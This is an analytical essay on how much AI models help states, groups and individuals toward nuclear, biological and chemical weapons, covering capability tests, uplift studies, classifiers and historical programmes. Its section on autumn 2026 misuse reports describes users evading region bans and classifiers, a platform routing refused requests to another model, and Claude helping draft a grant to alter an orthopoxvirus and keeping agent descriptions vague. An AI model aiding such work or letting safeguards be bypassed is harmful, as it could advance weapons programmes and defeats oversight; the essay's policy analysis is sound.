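When AI companies release a major model, they usually publish a system card that describes its tests and safeguards. Outside evaluators sometimes publish their own findings. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers a model that OpenAI released in November 2026. With its biological classifiers off, the model scored about 61 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, about three points above its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Experts scored 21.6 percent. The new model scored lower than GPT-6 Astra on two other biology benchmarks, and SecureBio saw no distinct step change in biological capability.

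A score almost three times the experts' is evidence that the model has a lot of relevant knowledge, including some that specialists lack, but not that anyone could use that knowledge to make a weapon. Nor does it make the model three times as useful as an expert. When researchers measure experts on such benchmarks, they typically allow 15 to 30 minutes a question and no help from colleagues. In a real laboratory, an expert can repeat an experiment the next week and ask a colleague for help.

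OpenAI has also begun to test whether its models can carry out laboratory work, as well as what they know. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a simulated laboratory in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to run weeks of work on three harmless organisms without human guidance, including operating instruments and recovering from mistakes. Bajema and Zarka thought that robots that do hands-on work, among other developments, could enlarge AI's role, so this test addresses a gap in the testing. But the simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, and OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying.

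In another exercise that Turner describes, two leading experts in pandemic science used a version of the model without safeguards to look for ideas for new biological threats. They used simple, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialised knowledge might. They judged the model weak at this task and poor at combining known concepts into anything new. This is mildly reassuring about new threats, but it is little evidence of how much the model would help someone reproduce a known one.

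Scores also depend on how often a model refuses to answer. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) describes GPT-Rosalind-6, which OpenAI supplies only to approved organisations. It is GPT-6 Astra with no extra training, but OpenAI lets it answer more questions. On a test of hazardous biological knowledge, GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2 percent of questions and scored 63.3 percent, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4 percent and scored 78.3 percent. Since the underlying model is the same, the fifteen-point gap comes from what OpenAI lets each version answer. OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, to allow for ability that safety training may hide. GPT-Rosalind-6 reached 85 percent on that measure, above the 80 percent that OpenAI treats as a sign of high capability.

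A reader needs to know whether the tested version of a model had its safeguards on. If it did, the test measures how much help an ordinary user would get. Tests without safeguards measure how much help someone might get by defeating them or by having special permission.

Companies' risk ratings for their models are not test results either. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in 2025, it treated the model as "High" in biological and chemical risk as a precaution, and said in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the same rating to all three models in the family it covers.

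Anthropic has taken a similar approach. According to MCNAIR, which reviewed the company's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known chemical or biological weapons. It therefore tested mainly whether Mythos 5.1 could replace or greatly speed up expert researchers. This complicates the comparison between weapons, because a company that assumes its models help novices has less reason to measure by how much, and its newer tests increasingly focus on whether models extend what experts can do.

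### Thin evidence on chemistry

The best-known experiment on AI and chemical weapons predates ChatGPT. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues, at a small American drug-discovery company, reported that they had taken software they normally used to avoid toxic molecules and had it look for them instead. Within hours it proposed tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including known nerve agents and new compounds. The researchers did not make any of them.

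Their experiment showed that skilled chemists using a specialised tool could generate dangerous designs very quickly. It did not measure uplift, because no comparison group tried the same task without the tool. It also dealt with the design of new agents, a stage at which attempts to make chemical weapons rarely fail.

Researchers have published few measurements of how much language models help with chemical weapons. Gupta and colleagues list ten earlier studies of AI uplift with human participants, none of them about chemistry alone. Nine dealt wholly or mainly with biology, and the tenth, by Anthropic in 2024, covered all CBRN weapons together and found no significant uplift.

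The companies' ratings can hide this gap because they combine biological and chemical risk. OpenAI rated GPT-Rosalind-6 "High" for the two together, but the hazard test that Infobae describes in detail is about biology. A shared rating may be sensible as a precaution, since much of the same general laboratory knowledge is useful in both fields, but it can't show whether AI helps more with one than with the other.

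### Nuclear tests behind closed doors

An AI company can hire virologists to write and grade a test for its model. It can't easily do the same for nuclear weapons, because the most important details are classified. Testers without access to those details could not tell whether a model's answer was right, and a company that wrote down the correct answers would be creating a dangerous document. A test limited to public physics would mostly measure textbook knowledge.

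In the United States, the organisation with the necessary knowledge is the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. Anthropic began working with it in April 2024 to assess whether Claude models could contribute to nuclear proliferation. According to the press article *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*, the tests ran on Amazon cloud servers approved for Top Secret work, and NNSA staff red-teamed successive Claude models.

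The results of the NNSA's tests of Claude are largely secret. Anthropic has publicly described the arrangement and the safeguard that came out of it, but not what the testers got from Claude or how useful it would have been to a weapons programme. This secrecy is weak evidence of how much the models helped. The NNSA might keep the details secret to protect its questions even if the models gave no real help, and it would have more reason to if they gave a lot. Classification helps explain why dozens of biological results are public but almost no nuclear ones, so readers can infer very little about nuclear uplift from the gap.

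One objection in the same article is that North Korea built nuclear weapons without a chatbot. This shows that a determined state doesn't need AI, but not whether AI would let it build them sooner, more cheaply or with fewer people.

The public product of the arrangement is a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA and Anthropic had to build it without sharing their secrets. The NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs at a classification level that the company's staff could see. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, tested it on invented conversations, and sent the results to the NNSA to check. It then refined the classifier and repeated the process. Using invented prompts also meant that the government did not have to read real users' conversations. FedScoop reports that there were more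 than 300 of these prompts.

When Anthropic announced the classifier on 21 August 2025, Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that it was 96 percent accurate in testing. According to Anthropic, 96.2 percent of the classifier's labels were correct, and it detected 94.8 percent of harmful prompts and flagged no harmless ones.

These numbers imply that about 73 percent of the test prompts were harmful, because the classifier missed 5.2 percent of the harmful prompts and those misses made up 3.8 percent of all prompts. Roughly 80 of the 300 or so prompts were therefore harmless. The classifier made no mistakes on them, which is encouraging, but one that wrongly flagged 3 percent of harmless conversations would still have a reasonable chance of doing as well.

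A small error rate matters much more in real use, where harmful conversations are rare. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 conversations about nuclear subjects is harmful and that the classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It would raise about 100 false alarms for every real case. Anthropic found false alarms once it began using the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic. Events in the Middle East had prompted many people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations. A second step, reviewing several flagged conversations together, showed that these were harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

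The classifier is a model safeguard, and the 96 percent figure measures how accurately it sorts conversations, not how much Claude could help someone build a nuclear bomb. The classifier would be just as accurate if the conversations it caught contained nothing useful to a weapons programme.

### One study across the weapons

Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, ran the broadest published test so far of how much AI helps people plan attacks, using the same method for all the CBRN weapons. They recruited more than 500 people with little or no training in the relevant field and had them write attack plans. One group had only the internet, and another also had an unreleased AI model from the start. A third group wrote a plan without AI on the first day and revised it with AI on the second, so the researchers could measure AI's help with creating a plan separately from its help with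 improving one.

Technical experts and specialists in terrorism or security then marked the plans without knowing which ones AI had helped with. A gain counted as "material uplift" only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the marking scale, for both new and revised plans. Nobody carried out any part of a plan.

| Weapon | What participants planned | Material uplift | AI instruction rated expert-level | Rated chance of delivery with AI | Study's threshold for that chance |
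|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | An attack causing at least 100 casualties | No | 69% | 11% | 55% |
| Biological | An attack causing at least 100 serious infections | No | 19% | 7% | 26% |
| Radiological | Exposing at least 100 people to dangerous radiation | Yes | 68% | 23% | 7% |
| Nuclear | Obtaining fissile material for one weapon and smuggling it abroad | No | 26% | 8% | 17% |

Only the third column compares people with AI to people without it. AI gave material uplift only for radiological weapons, and Amazon added safeguards and retested the model until it no longer crossed the thresholds. For chemical weapons, AI improved some of the practical side of existing plans but not the science. A "no" means that the study found no large and consistent gain, but with around 45 people in each group, it could have missed a smaller one.

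The expert-level ratings describe the quality of the model's instruction, and the chances of delivery describe only the plans written with its help, so neither measures uplift. The thresholds in the last column differ greatly because they come from the historical record. In the database that Gupta and colleagues used, 214 of 387 chemical plots ended with the use of a chemical agent, but only 3 of 42 radiological plots ended in use. The radiological plans therefore had a much lower threshold to cross, although they also had the highest rated chance of delivery.

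Biology showed the least uplift of the four, which seems to contradict both the usual ranking and the fourfold gain on computer tasks. But the studies tested different tasks, and a novice who can answer a hard question correctly with AI may still produce a poor plan for an entire attack on a small budget. The studies also used different models, and Gupta and colleagues do not name theirs. Their result is a reason to doubt that benchmark gains carry over to whole attacks, but they tested only one model and one biological scenario, which is too little to overturn the ranking.

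The nuclear part of the study covered only getting fissile material and taking it across a border. Participants played a black-market smuggler with $75,000, ten times the budget in the other scenarios. They did not have to design or build a bomb, so there was no rating for mass casualties. The 17 percent threshold comes from 23 known thefts or illicit transfers of high-threat material, after which authorities recovered the material in 19 cases. It therefore measures how often material stays missing once someone has taken it, whereas participants first had to plan how to get it.

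Getting the material is the limiting step for non-state actors, so this is the right stage to test for them. The finding that AI gave novices no meaningful help with it supports the argument that such groups gain little from AI. The finding provides almost no evidence about states, because Gupta and colleagues excluded anyone who had taken more than two courses in nuclear science, and the scenario did not involve enrichment, reactors or weapon design. A test of what AI adds to a state programme would need experienced engineers as participants and people with access to classified information to mark their work.

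The radiological result is no substitute for such a test, because a radiological device needs no fissile material. The study found uplift for radiological weapons but not for nuclear ones, and its nuclear result does not cover states, so it does not show whether AI would help a state build a nuclear weapon.

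## Working out whether states, groups or individuals gain most

The public tests mostly measure how much AI helps novices, and none covers engineers in a state nuclear programme. The actors who might seek these weapons lack different things. Most fit one of four types: an untrained individual, an organised group with money and some scientists, a state with little relevant industry, and a latent state with its own reactors.

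Righetti sorts biological attackers in a similar way. The lowest tier is one to five people with a basic home set-up, between $10,000 and $1 million, and no more than an undergraduate degree. A group with up to tens of people with relevant PhDs might have $1 million to $100 million, and a world-class team, probably backed by a state, up to $10 billion. Righetti models only individuals and very small groups, partly because they are among the least likely to succeed today, which leaves AI more room to improve their chances.

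The table shows what each actor lacks and what AI could do about it. The last column is a judgement based on the evidence so far.

| Actor | What it mainly lacks | What AI can supply | Where AI probably adds most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individual | Knowledge, practical skill, money and materials | Explanations, planning and troubleshooting | Biological weapons, including simple toxins |
| Organised group | Experience in several fields, and advisers it can safely consult | Specialist advice and checks on its own work | Biological weapons |
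| State with little relevant industry | Plants, equipment and trained staff | Teaching, and help with buying abroad | Biological and chemical weapons |
| Latent state | A decision to build, and experience of weapon design | Faster simulation and engineering | Unclear; perhaps as much for nuclear as for biological weapons |

Amateurs have already turned to AI. In 2025 the Indian authorities disclosed a suspected plot in which a doctor and others allegedly used chatbots and AI search tools to learn about making ricin, a plant toxin. It is unclear whether the answers helped them, according to a Guardian analysis summarised by the Greek news site enikos.gr. Ricin does not spread from person to person, so an attack with it would be more like a poisoning than an epidemic.

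The same analysis cites Martin Pacesa, a professor at the University of Zurich, who points out that a physics graduate can design a nuclear bomb in theory but can't get the uranium for it. He thinks something similar holds in biology, where AI does not replace facilities and materials. His comparison fairly considers the same kind of person in both cases, but it makes the barriers look more alike than they are, because much biological equipment is sold openly, unlike highly enriched uranium.

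### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the most useful historical case for this comparison because it pursued nuclear, biological and chemical weapons with the same money, leaders and purpose. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and more in Russia. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that a world-ending war was near.

Righetti cites an estimate that the cult spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction, out of a fortune of $0.5 billion to $2 billion. He also gives estimates of $30 million for South Africa's biological weapons programme and $80 million for Iraq's. These figures may not be in the same year's prices, but the cult spent about as much as a small state programme.

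Aum Shinrikyo's biological work failed. Between 1990 and 1995, members of the cult tried several times to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax, but investigators never confirmed any victims. The man in charge had studied virology as a graduate student, yet the anthrax the cult released was a harmless strain.

The cult had more success with sarin. Its attack in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 killed eight people, including one who died years later, and its attack on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995 killed at least 13. More than 5,000 people went to hospital after the subway attack, many of them frightened but not poisoned. Even so, the cult fell far short of what Asahara wanted. It had built a plant to make sarin by the tonne, but the plant leaked and never reached that scale. Members rushed to make the sarin for the subway because they expected a police raid.

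The cult's nuclear effort hardly began. Members asked about buying a warhead in Russia, and the cult bought a sheep station in Western Australia where it hoped to mine uranium. It never obtained any fissile material.

AI would probably have made the most difference to the biological work. The cult could not consult outside specialists without giving itself away, but it could have asked a model why its attacks kept failing. Members might have learned from a capable model that their anthrax was harmless, provided they described it accurately and believed the answer. AI would not have given them practical skill or changed how the cult worked. Asahara promoted people for loyalty, and followers who fear their leader have good reason to hide a failure. Ouagrham-Gormley thinks analysts of AI overlook this kind of organisational problem.

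The cult already had a chemist who could make sarin. Advice from AI might have fixed some of the faults at the plant, but it could not have delayed the police. Even perfect advice would not have helped the cult build a nuclear bomb, because it had no way of getting fissile material.

One cult in the 1990s can't establish a rule, and a better biologist might have changed the result. Still, the case supports ranking nuclear weapons low for a rich and determined group. It also suggests that the type of weapon such a group is most likely to succeed with, which was chemical in this case, may not be the type AI helps it with most.

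A more recent group shows how AI can stand in for missing staff. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a cell in northern Yemen that used Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The cell got its software written, but its test-firing of one rocket apparently failed, and within hours it was asking Claude what had gone wrong. These were conventional weapons, but nuclear, biological and chemical weapons also need a means of delivery.

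### States with and without the industry

A state with little industry can still set up laboratories and import chemicals. Iraq made chemical weapons in the 1980s and used them against Iran and its own Kurdish population. Nuclear weapons are much harder for such a state to make. Libya bought enrichment equipment and weapon-design documents from the smuggling network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, but when it gave up its programme in December 2003 it had not enriched a significant amount of uranium. It had too few engineers and factories to use what it had bought.

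AI could help train those engineers, though this would take years. North Korea, which is also poor, built its weapons only after decades of running reactors and training staff.

Help with buying equipment might matter sooner. Anthropic found a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau using Claude to find intermediaries and write the paperwork for goods that European trade controls blocked. None of the goods Anthropic lists was specifically nuclear. But a state that can't make its own equipment has to buy it abroad, and Anthropic says such procurement work is hard to detect because each request looks ordinary by itself.

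Japan is the usual example of a latent state. It has its own enrichment plant, tonnes of separated plutonium from civilian power, and first-rate engineers, but it has chosen not to build a bomb, and AI can't make that decision for it. If such a government changed its mind, AI might speed up design, simulation and manufacturing. Even a small gain could matter a great deal because the state would have so little left to do.

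### The warnings of autumn 2026

Anthropic's September report also describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. They are the best public evidence so far of skilled people using AI for such work. Anthropic did not name the countries or institutions involved, and it does not claim that the scientists intended harm. In all five cases, people evaded the company's ban on users in certain regions.

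Claude gave very different amounts of help in the five cases:

- **Chikungunya virus.** A classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to make this mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The application came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists, which then began sending refused requests to another company's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. Claude later helped to edit the project's research papers.
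- **Bird flu.** A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on how the virus adapts to mammals. Safeguards on the stronger models confined the researcher to weak ones, and Anthropic judged the uplift limited, mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design.
- **Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox.** Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The stated aim was to weaken a virus, so the classifiers let it through.
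- **Venoms and toxins.** Two researchers used Claude to redesign toxins for what they mostly described as medical purposes, with state support. One asked Claude to keep the descriptions of the agents vague in progress reports.

In the last two cases the classifier hardly intervened, because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons. A safeguard built for one type of actor can therefore miss another. Anthropic concludes that it should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked.

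If Anthropic's account is right, which outsiders can't check, the cases show that state-supported scientists will go to some trouble to get these models. They don't show that states gain more from AI than novices do, because Anthropic chose them as notable examples. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. That search could not have found a lone amateur.

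In his annual speech on 13 October 2026, Sir Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, named biological weapons as "the misuse case to which I'd attach greatest weight", while stressing that the danger was "not yet realised", as LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* reports. Answering questions afterwards, he worried that actors of "comparatively low sophistication" might gain abilities if model safeguards failed. He described the possibility that AI could generate new pathogens as a separate risk. The first risk is about novice uplift and the second is closer to raising the ceiling, so a headline about "AI and bioweapons" combines two dangers that may come from different people.

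MI5 has caught terrorists using AI to improve their reconnaissance and attack methods, but McCallum did not publish evidence of a biological plot that AI had made possible. MI5 has also set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre to "separate the bluster from the realities", as quoted in CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*.

Several specialists see the nearer danger in organisations and states that already have experienced scientists and high-security laboratories. Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, told the Guardian that these are her main concern today. According to enikos.gr's summary of her view, AI strengthens existing expertise rather than removing the need for it. This fits the bird-flu case, in which the researcher's group probably had virus samples and Claude helped with the analysis.

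Others doubt that today's models help anyone much. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told the New York Times that chatbots such as Claude have so far had a fairly small effect on biological risk, according to another enikos.gr summary. He expects specialised biological models to matter more. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told The Cipher Brief that neither language models nor biological models yet appear able to design the agents that worry experts most.

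Lentzos's and McCallum's views are largely compatible, because McCallum was describing what could happen if safeguards fail, and Lentzos was describing who could use AI's help now. Present evidence favours Lentzos on timing, since novices made no clear gain in the largest laboratory trial. Newer models could change that result for novices while also helping professionals.

### Wanting a weapon and being able to make one

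AI can make an actor more capable without changing what the actor wants. Bajema and Zarka call intent "a decisive factor" and note that more capability does not automatically lead anyone to develop or use a weapon.

Few groups have seriously tried to get these weapons. Most groups have political aims and need supporters, who might turn away if the group killed many people with disease. An epidemic could also kill the group's own people. Conventional methods can also kill more people for less money. According to figures that Righetti cites, al-Qaeda spent about $900,000 on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people. Aum Shinrikyo spent more than 60 times as much on its special weapons and killed about 20 people with them.

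McCallum gives more weight to the difficulty of getting such weapons. He said that many terrorists since the 11 September attacks "would dearly love" to have chemical, biological or radiological weapons, but have not found them easy to get. If he is right, some terrorists who appear uninterested have been discouraged by the difficulty, and easier access would lead to more attempts.

The historical record doesn't show which explanation matters more. Inglesby points out that nobody knows how many biological plots failed, how many the authorities stopped and how many the plotters abandoned as too hard. It is also hard for outsiders to distinguish a group that gave up because the science was too difficult from one that was never interested.

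Righetti takes a middle position in his model. He puts the yearly chance that someone able to make a virus will try at about 0.3 in a million for PhDs in laboratory biology, 0.03 in a million for science and engineering graduates and 0.01 in a million for everyone else. In his scenario with AI, he doubles the chance for the two less trained groups and leaves it unchanged for the PhDs. The number of people who could engineer a virus without being stopped rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, so the model would show a large increase in risk even if AI made nobody more willing. The rates of trying are informed guesses about very rare behaviour, and halving them would halve the estimated risk.

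Easier access would probably change intent most among individuals and small groups, who have no voters, allies or territory to lose. Aum's leaders, for example, wanted mass death for its own sake and kept trying through years of failure. A contagious agent would appeal to such people because, unlike guns and explosives, it could spread beyond the people first attacked.

States decide differently, because a government considering a bomb has to think about its rivals, its allies, possible sanctions and the risk of being attacked before the bomb is finished. Germany and Japan have had the necessary skills for decades and have not built one. AI does little to change these considerations, although a government that expected AI to speed up its programme might think it had a better chance of finishing before anyone could intervene.

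Scientists in a state programme may not share the government's intent or even know of it. According to Anthropic, the Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. An AI company that looks for hostile intent in users' messages could miss such a programme, because the scientists sending them might have none.

### Comparing a novice with a state

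Many writers who compare AI's effect on different weapons assume a different actor for each weapon. They picture a novice when discussing biology, because most tests study novices, and a government when discussing nuclear weapons, because only governments have built them. They then attribute a difference in AI's effect to the weapon when it comes from the actor.

The invented example used earlier to explain the limiting step shows how misleading this can be. AI made a group seeking a pathogen nine times as likely to succeed, and a state seeking a bomb only 1.27 times as likely. The roughly sevenfold difference between these gains comes entirely from the actor, so it doesn't show that AI helps more with biology. The group seeking a bomb had the same ninefold gain. If the same state sought a pathogen, with the same chances at the knowledge steps and a 0.95 chance of getting the materials, its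 chance of success would rise from about 0.61 to 0.77, which is also a 1.27-fold gain.

The absolute gains do depend on the weapon, but by very different amounts:

| Added chance of success from AI | Seeking a pathogen | Seeking a nuclear weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Group | 0.096 | 0.000032 |
| State that already enriches uranium | 0.16 | 0.085 |

AI adds far more to the group's biological attempt than to its nuclear one. For the state, the biological gain is only about twice the nuclear gain, and the two would be roughly equal if AI also helped the state run its enrichment plants. Comparing the group's pathogen with the state's bomb would give biology a small lead, 0.096 against 0.085, but that comparison mixes two actors and isn't accurate for either.

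These numbers are illustrative and leave out how often each actor would try. Still, they suggest that the usual ranking is secure for individuals and groups but much less so for capable states.

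## Estimating the chance that a programme or attacker is found

Someone can still stop an attempt that would work technically. The usual ranking relies partly on this, since its supporters regard a bomb programme as hard to hide.

Someone may discover a programme or plot before anyone uses the weapon, or investigators may trace an attack to the people behind it afterwards. These two chances need separate estimates because they can differ a great deal for the same weapon. Discovery can prevent the harm, and the prospect of being traced may discourage other attempts, though tracing comes too late for the victims.

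### The signs a programme leaves

The plants that make fissile material are large and distinctive. An enrichment plant needs big buildings, a reliable power supply and specialised equipment, and most countries would have to buy much of that equipment abroad. A reactor gives off heat, and separating plutonium from used fuel releases detectable gases.

Weaponisation leaves far fewer signs than the production of fissile material. Allison and Herzog (2025) note in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that it can be done in small laboratories or scattered buildings, so monitoring has long concentrated on fissile material production. Thorne (1992) reports in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that inspectors at one Iraqi site noticed an electrical supply far too large for the transformer factory Iraq claimed was there. But weapon development occupied two buildings in central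 Baghdad, which inspectors found only with the help of intelligence.

The claim that nuclear programmes are hard to hide therefore applies mainly to producing fissile material. A group that steals highly enriched uranium has no plant for a satellite to see, and is most likely to be noticed during the theft. A state that already has a stock of material has less to hide. Before the United States and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Inspectors have not returned to those sites, and nobody outside Iran can confirm how much of the material remains, according to *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026).

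This weakens the argument most for latent states, because AI is most likely to help them with design and simulation, the work that leaves the fewest signs.

A biological programme can be much smaller than a nuclear one, and its buildings may look from the outside like a vaccine plant or a university department. The signs are more often unusual purchases, military funding, an accident or a scientist who reveals the work. Chemical programmes fall between nuclear and biological ones in how easy they are to detect. A large chemical arsenal requires bulk precursors, storage and munitions, but the factory may look like a pesticide plant.

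### How long programmes stayed hidden

The table sets out seven well-documented cases. The starting dates are approximate, and intelligence agencies often had suspicions well before the date of exposure.

| Case | Hidden | For about | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear: Iraq | 1981–1991 | 10 years | Defeat in war, then inspections aided by intelligence and a defector |
| Nuclear: the Khan network | 1987–2003 | 16 years | Western intelligence work and the seizure of a shipment to Libya |
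| Nuclear: Iran's enrichment programme | 1985–2002 | 17 years | An exiled opposition group |
| Nuclear: Syria's reactor | 2001–2007 | 6 years | Israeli intelligence, followed by an air strike |
| Biological: the Soviet Union after signing the 1972 ban | 1972–1989 | 17 years | A defector |
| Biological: Iraq | 1985–1995 | 10 years | Inspectors' checks on imports, then a defector |
| Chemical: weapons Syria failed to declare | 2013–2026 | Over 12 years | The fall of the government |

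The nuclear cases were discovered after 6 to 17 years and the biological ones after 10 to 17. These ranges overlap, and the sample is too small for an average to mean much, so the dates do not show that nuclear programmes are discovered sooner. Every case except the Khan network is a state programme, which makes the record little help in estimating the chance that a small group with a laboratory is found.

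Davis and Kay, who both served on inspection teams in Iraq, estimate in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the country's nuclear programme involved about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Much of the early work took place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that IAEA inspectors visited twice a year. But they checked only what Iraq had declared, which Thorne says occupied not much more than a quarter of the site. Intelligence agencies and independent experts also overlooked signs of Iraq's main enrichment method, which many of them considered obsolete.

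Iraq also provides the closest thing to a fair comparison of nuclear and biological programmes. In April 1991 the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and let inspectors in. Iraq declared its enrichment work on 7 July, after inspectors had photographed a convoy carrying the equipment away. It did not admit to an offensive biological programme until July 1995, and it admitted filling weapons with biological agents only after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected that August.

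Iraq took three months to admit its nuclear programme but more than four years to admit its biological one, under the same government and Security Council resolution. The IAEA already had trained inspectors, while the biological teams had to start from nothing, which may explain some months of the delay but hardly four years. The main reason is probably that Iraq could present a biological plant as a civilian one, whereas nuclear equipment is hard to explain away once inspectors have seen it.

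The Soviet biological weapons programme was also hard to confirm from outside. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded the programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a weapons programme but could not prove it. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain and described the work.

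Syria hid both nuclear and chemical work. Its reactor was nearly complete when Israel destroyed it, according to a second report by Murphy (2026). The government cleared the site and denied that it had been a reactor. The IAEA judged in 2011 that it very likely was one, but the agency wanted to assess three other locations and could not, according to an IAEA (2012) report. It did not confirm the reactor until 2026, after a new government had opened the country to inspectors. It also identified a plant that had made the reactor's fuel and verified about 73 tonnes of uranium metal at a connected site. The reactor project, the most visible part of the programme, had lasted about six years before Israel's attack, and the fuel stayed hidden from inspectors for another nineteen.

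Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack at Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to destroy. Inspectors soon doubted the declaration, and Syria had amended it 20 times by October 2024, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) lists 26 declared locations and more than 100 others that may have been involved in the programme. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, including some rockets of the type used at Ghouta (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*).

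The following month the new government added a production facility and two storage facilities to the declaration, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. Inspectors had known for years that the declaration was incomplete, but that was not enough to work out where to look or to gain access.

People with inside knowledge helped expose at least four of the seven cases. A 2005 study by the US National Academies similarly concluded that human sources are the surest way to find a hidden stock of nuclear weapons or material, because storing it takes few people and little activity. Imports are a less reliable clue than they seem. Good Authority, a political science site, reports that intelligence assessments of nuclear programmes that import heavily have typically been less accurate than others, although assessments have tended to be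 better where IAEA inspections were stricter. The Khan network sold equipment across several countries for more than a decade before governments broke it up.

### The programmes nobody found

The table includes only cases that somebody found, so it is not evidence that nuclear programmes are always caught.

Allison and Herzog count four secret nuclear efforts beyond basic research that came to light between 1991 and 2024, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. This count alone is not enough to estimate the chance of detection. There would be four discoveries if four states tried and detection was certain, but also, on average, if eight states tried and each had an even chance of escaping.

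South Africa built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before announcing this in 1993. Other governments had suspected a programme since the 1970s, but none had stopped it. In 2014 the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Pentagon study finds agencies ill-equipped to detect emerging nuclear nations* described a three-year review by a Pentagon advisory board, which found that the abilities needed to uncover undeclared facilities were "inadequate" or, more often, did not exist. Satellites and sensors have improved since then, so this evidence applies to the period when most of the known cases occurred, not to today.

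The record of past programmes and attackers is probably less complete for biological weapons than for nuclear weapons. A government that has built a nuclear arsenal usually wants its rivals to know or at least suspect, since a secret weapon can't deter them, and a nuclear test is hard to hide. A biological programme can close down without leaving anything for outsiders to notice, and a group that failed to grow its agent may never have been noticed.

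Intelligence agencies can also raise false alarms. US analysts missed a real Iraqi weapons programme before 1991, then wrongly believed before the 2003 invasion that Iraq still had one. The French institute Ifri notes that this second failure led some people to question whether intelligence could monitor small secret programmes at all. A detection system that raises more alarms is therefore not necessarily better.

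Discovery does not always stop a programme. Other governments knew about North Korea's nuclear work by the early 1990s, but North Korea still tested a bomb in 2006. The expected-harm formula uses the chance that nobody stops the attempt, which is at least as high as the chance that nobody notices it. Early warning still gives governments more options, as the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* argues about Israel's programme. Nuclear programmes are at a disadvantage here because building the plants takes years, which gives rivals time for sanctions, sabotage or an air strike. Police who discover a biological plot may have only days to stop it.

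### Tracing an attack afterwards

Nuclear forensics is the study of nuclear material, or of debris from a nuclear explosion, to find out how and where the material was made. The proportions of isotopes and impurities can indicate the type of reactor or enrichment plant that produced it. According to Lehman (2016), the US Air Force learned a great deal about Soviet weapons and plutonium stocks during the early Cold War by sampling fallout from Soviet tests.

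Those analysts already knew who had carried out the tests. After a terrorist bombing, investigators would have to compare the debris with samples or records from possible sources, and some governments keep these secret. A match would show where the material came from, but not who stole or bought it. Still, the list of possible sources would be short, since only nine states have nuclear weapons and few others hold much usable material. Nobody has had to trace a nuclear attack by an unknown attacker, so confidence in the method rests on tests, exercises and seized material.

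Chemical attacks have given investigators more practice. In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. Eight days later Britain publicly blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The OPCW confirmed the chemical's identity in April, and British prosecutors announced charges against two Russian men in September. The agent's rarity narrowed the list of suspects, but investigators relied heavily on camera footage and travel records to identify the men.

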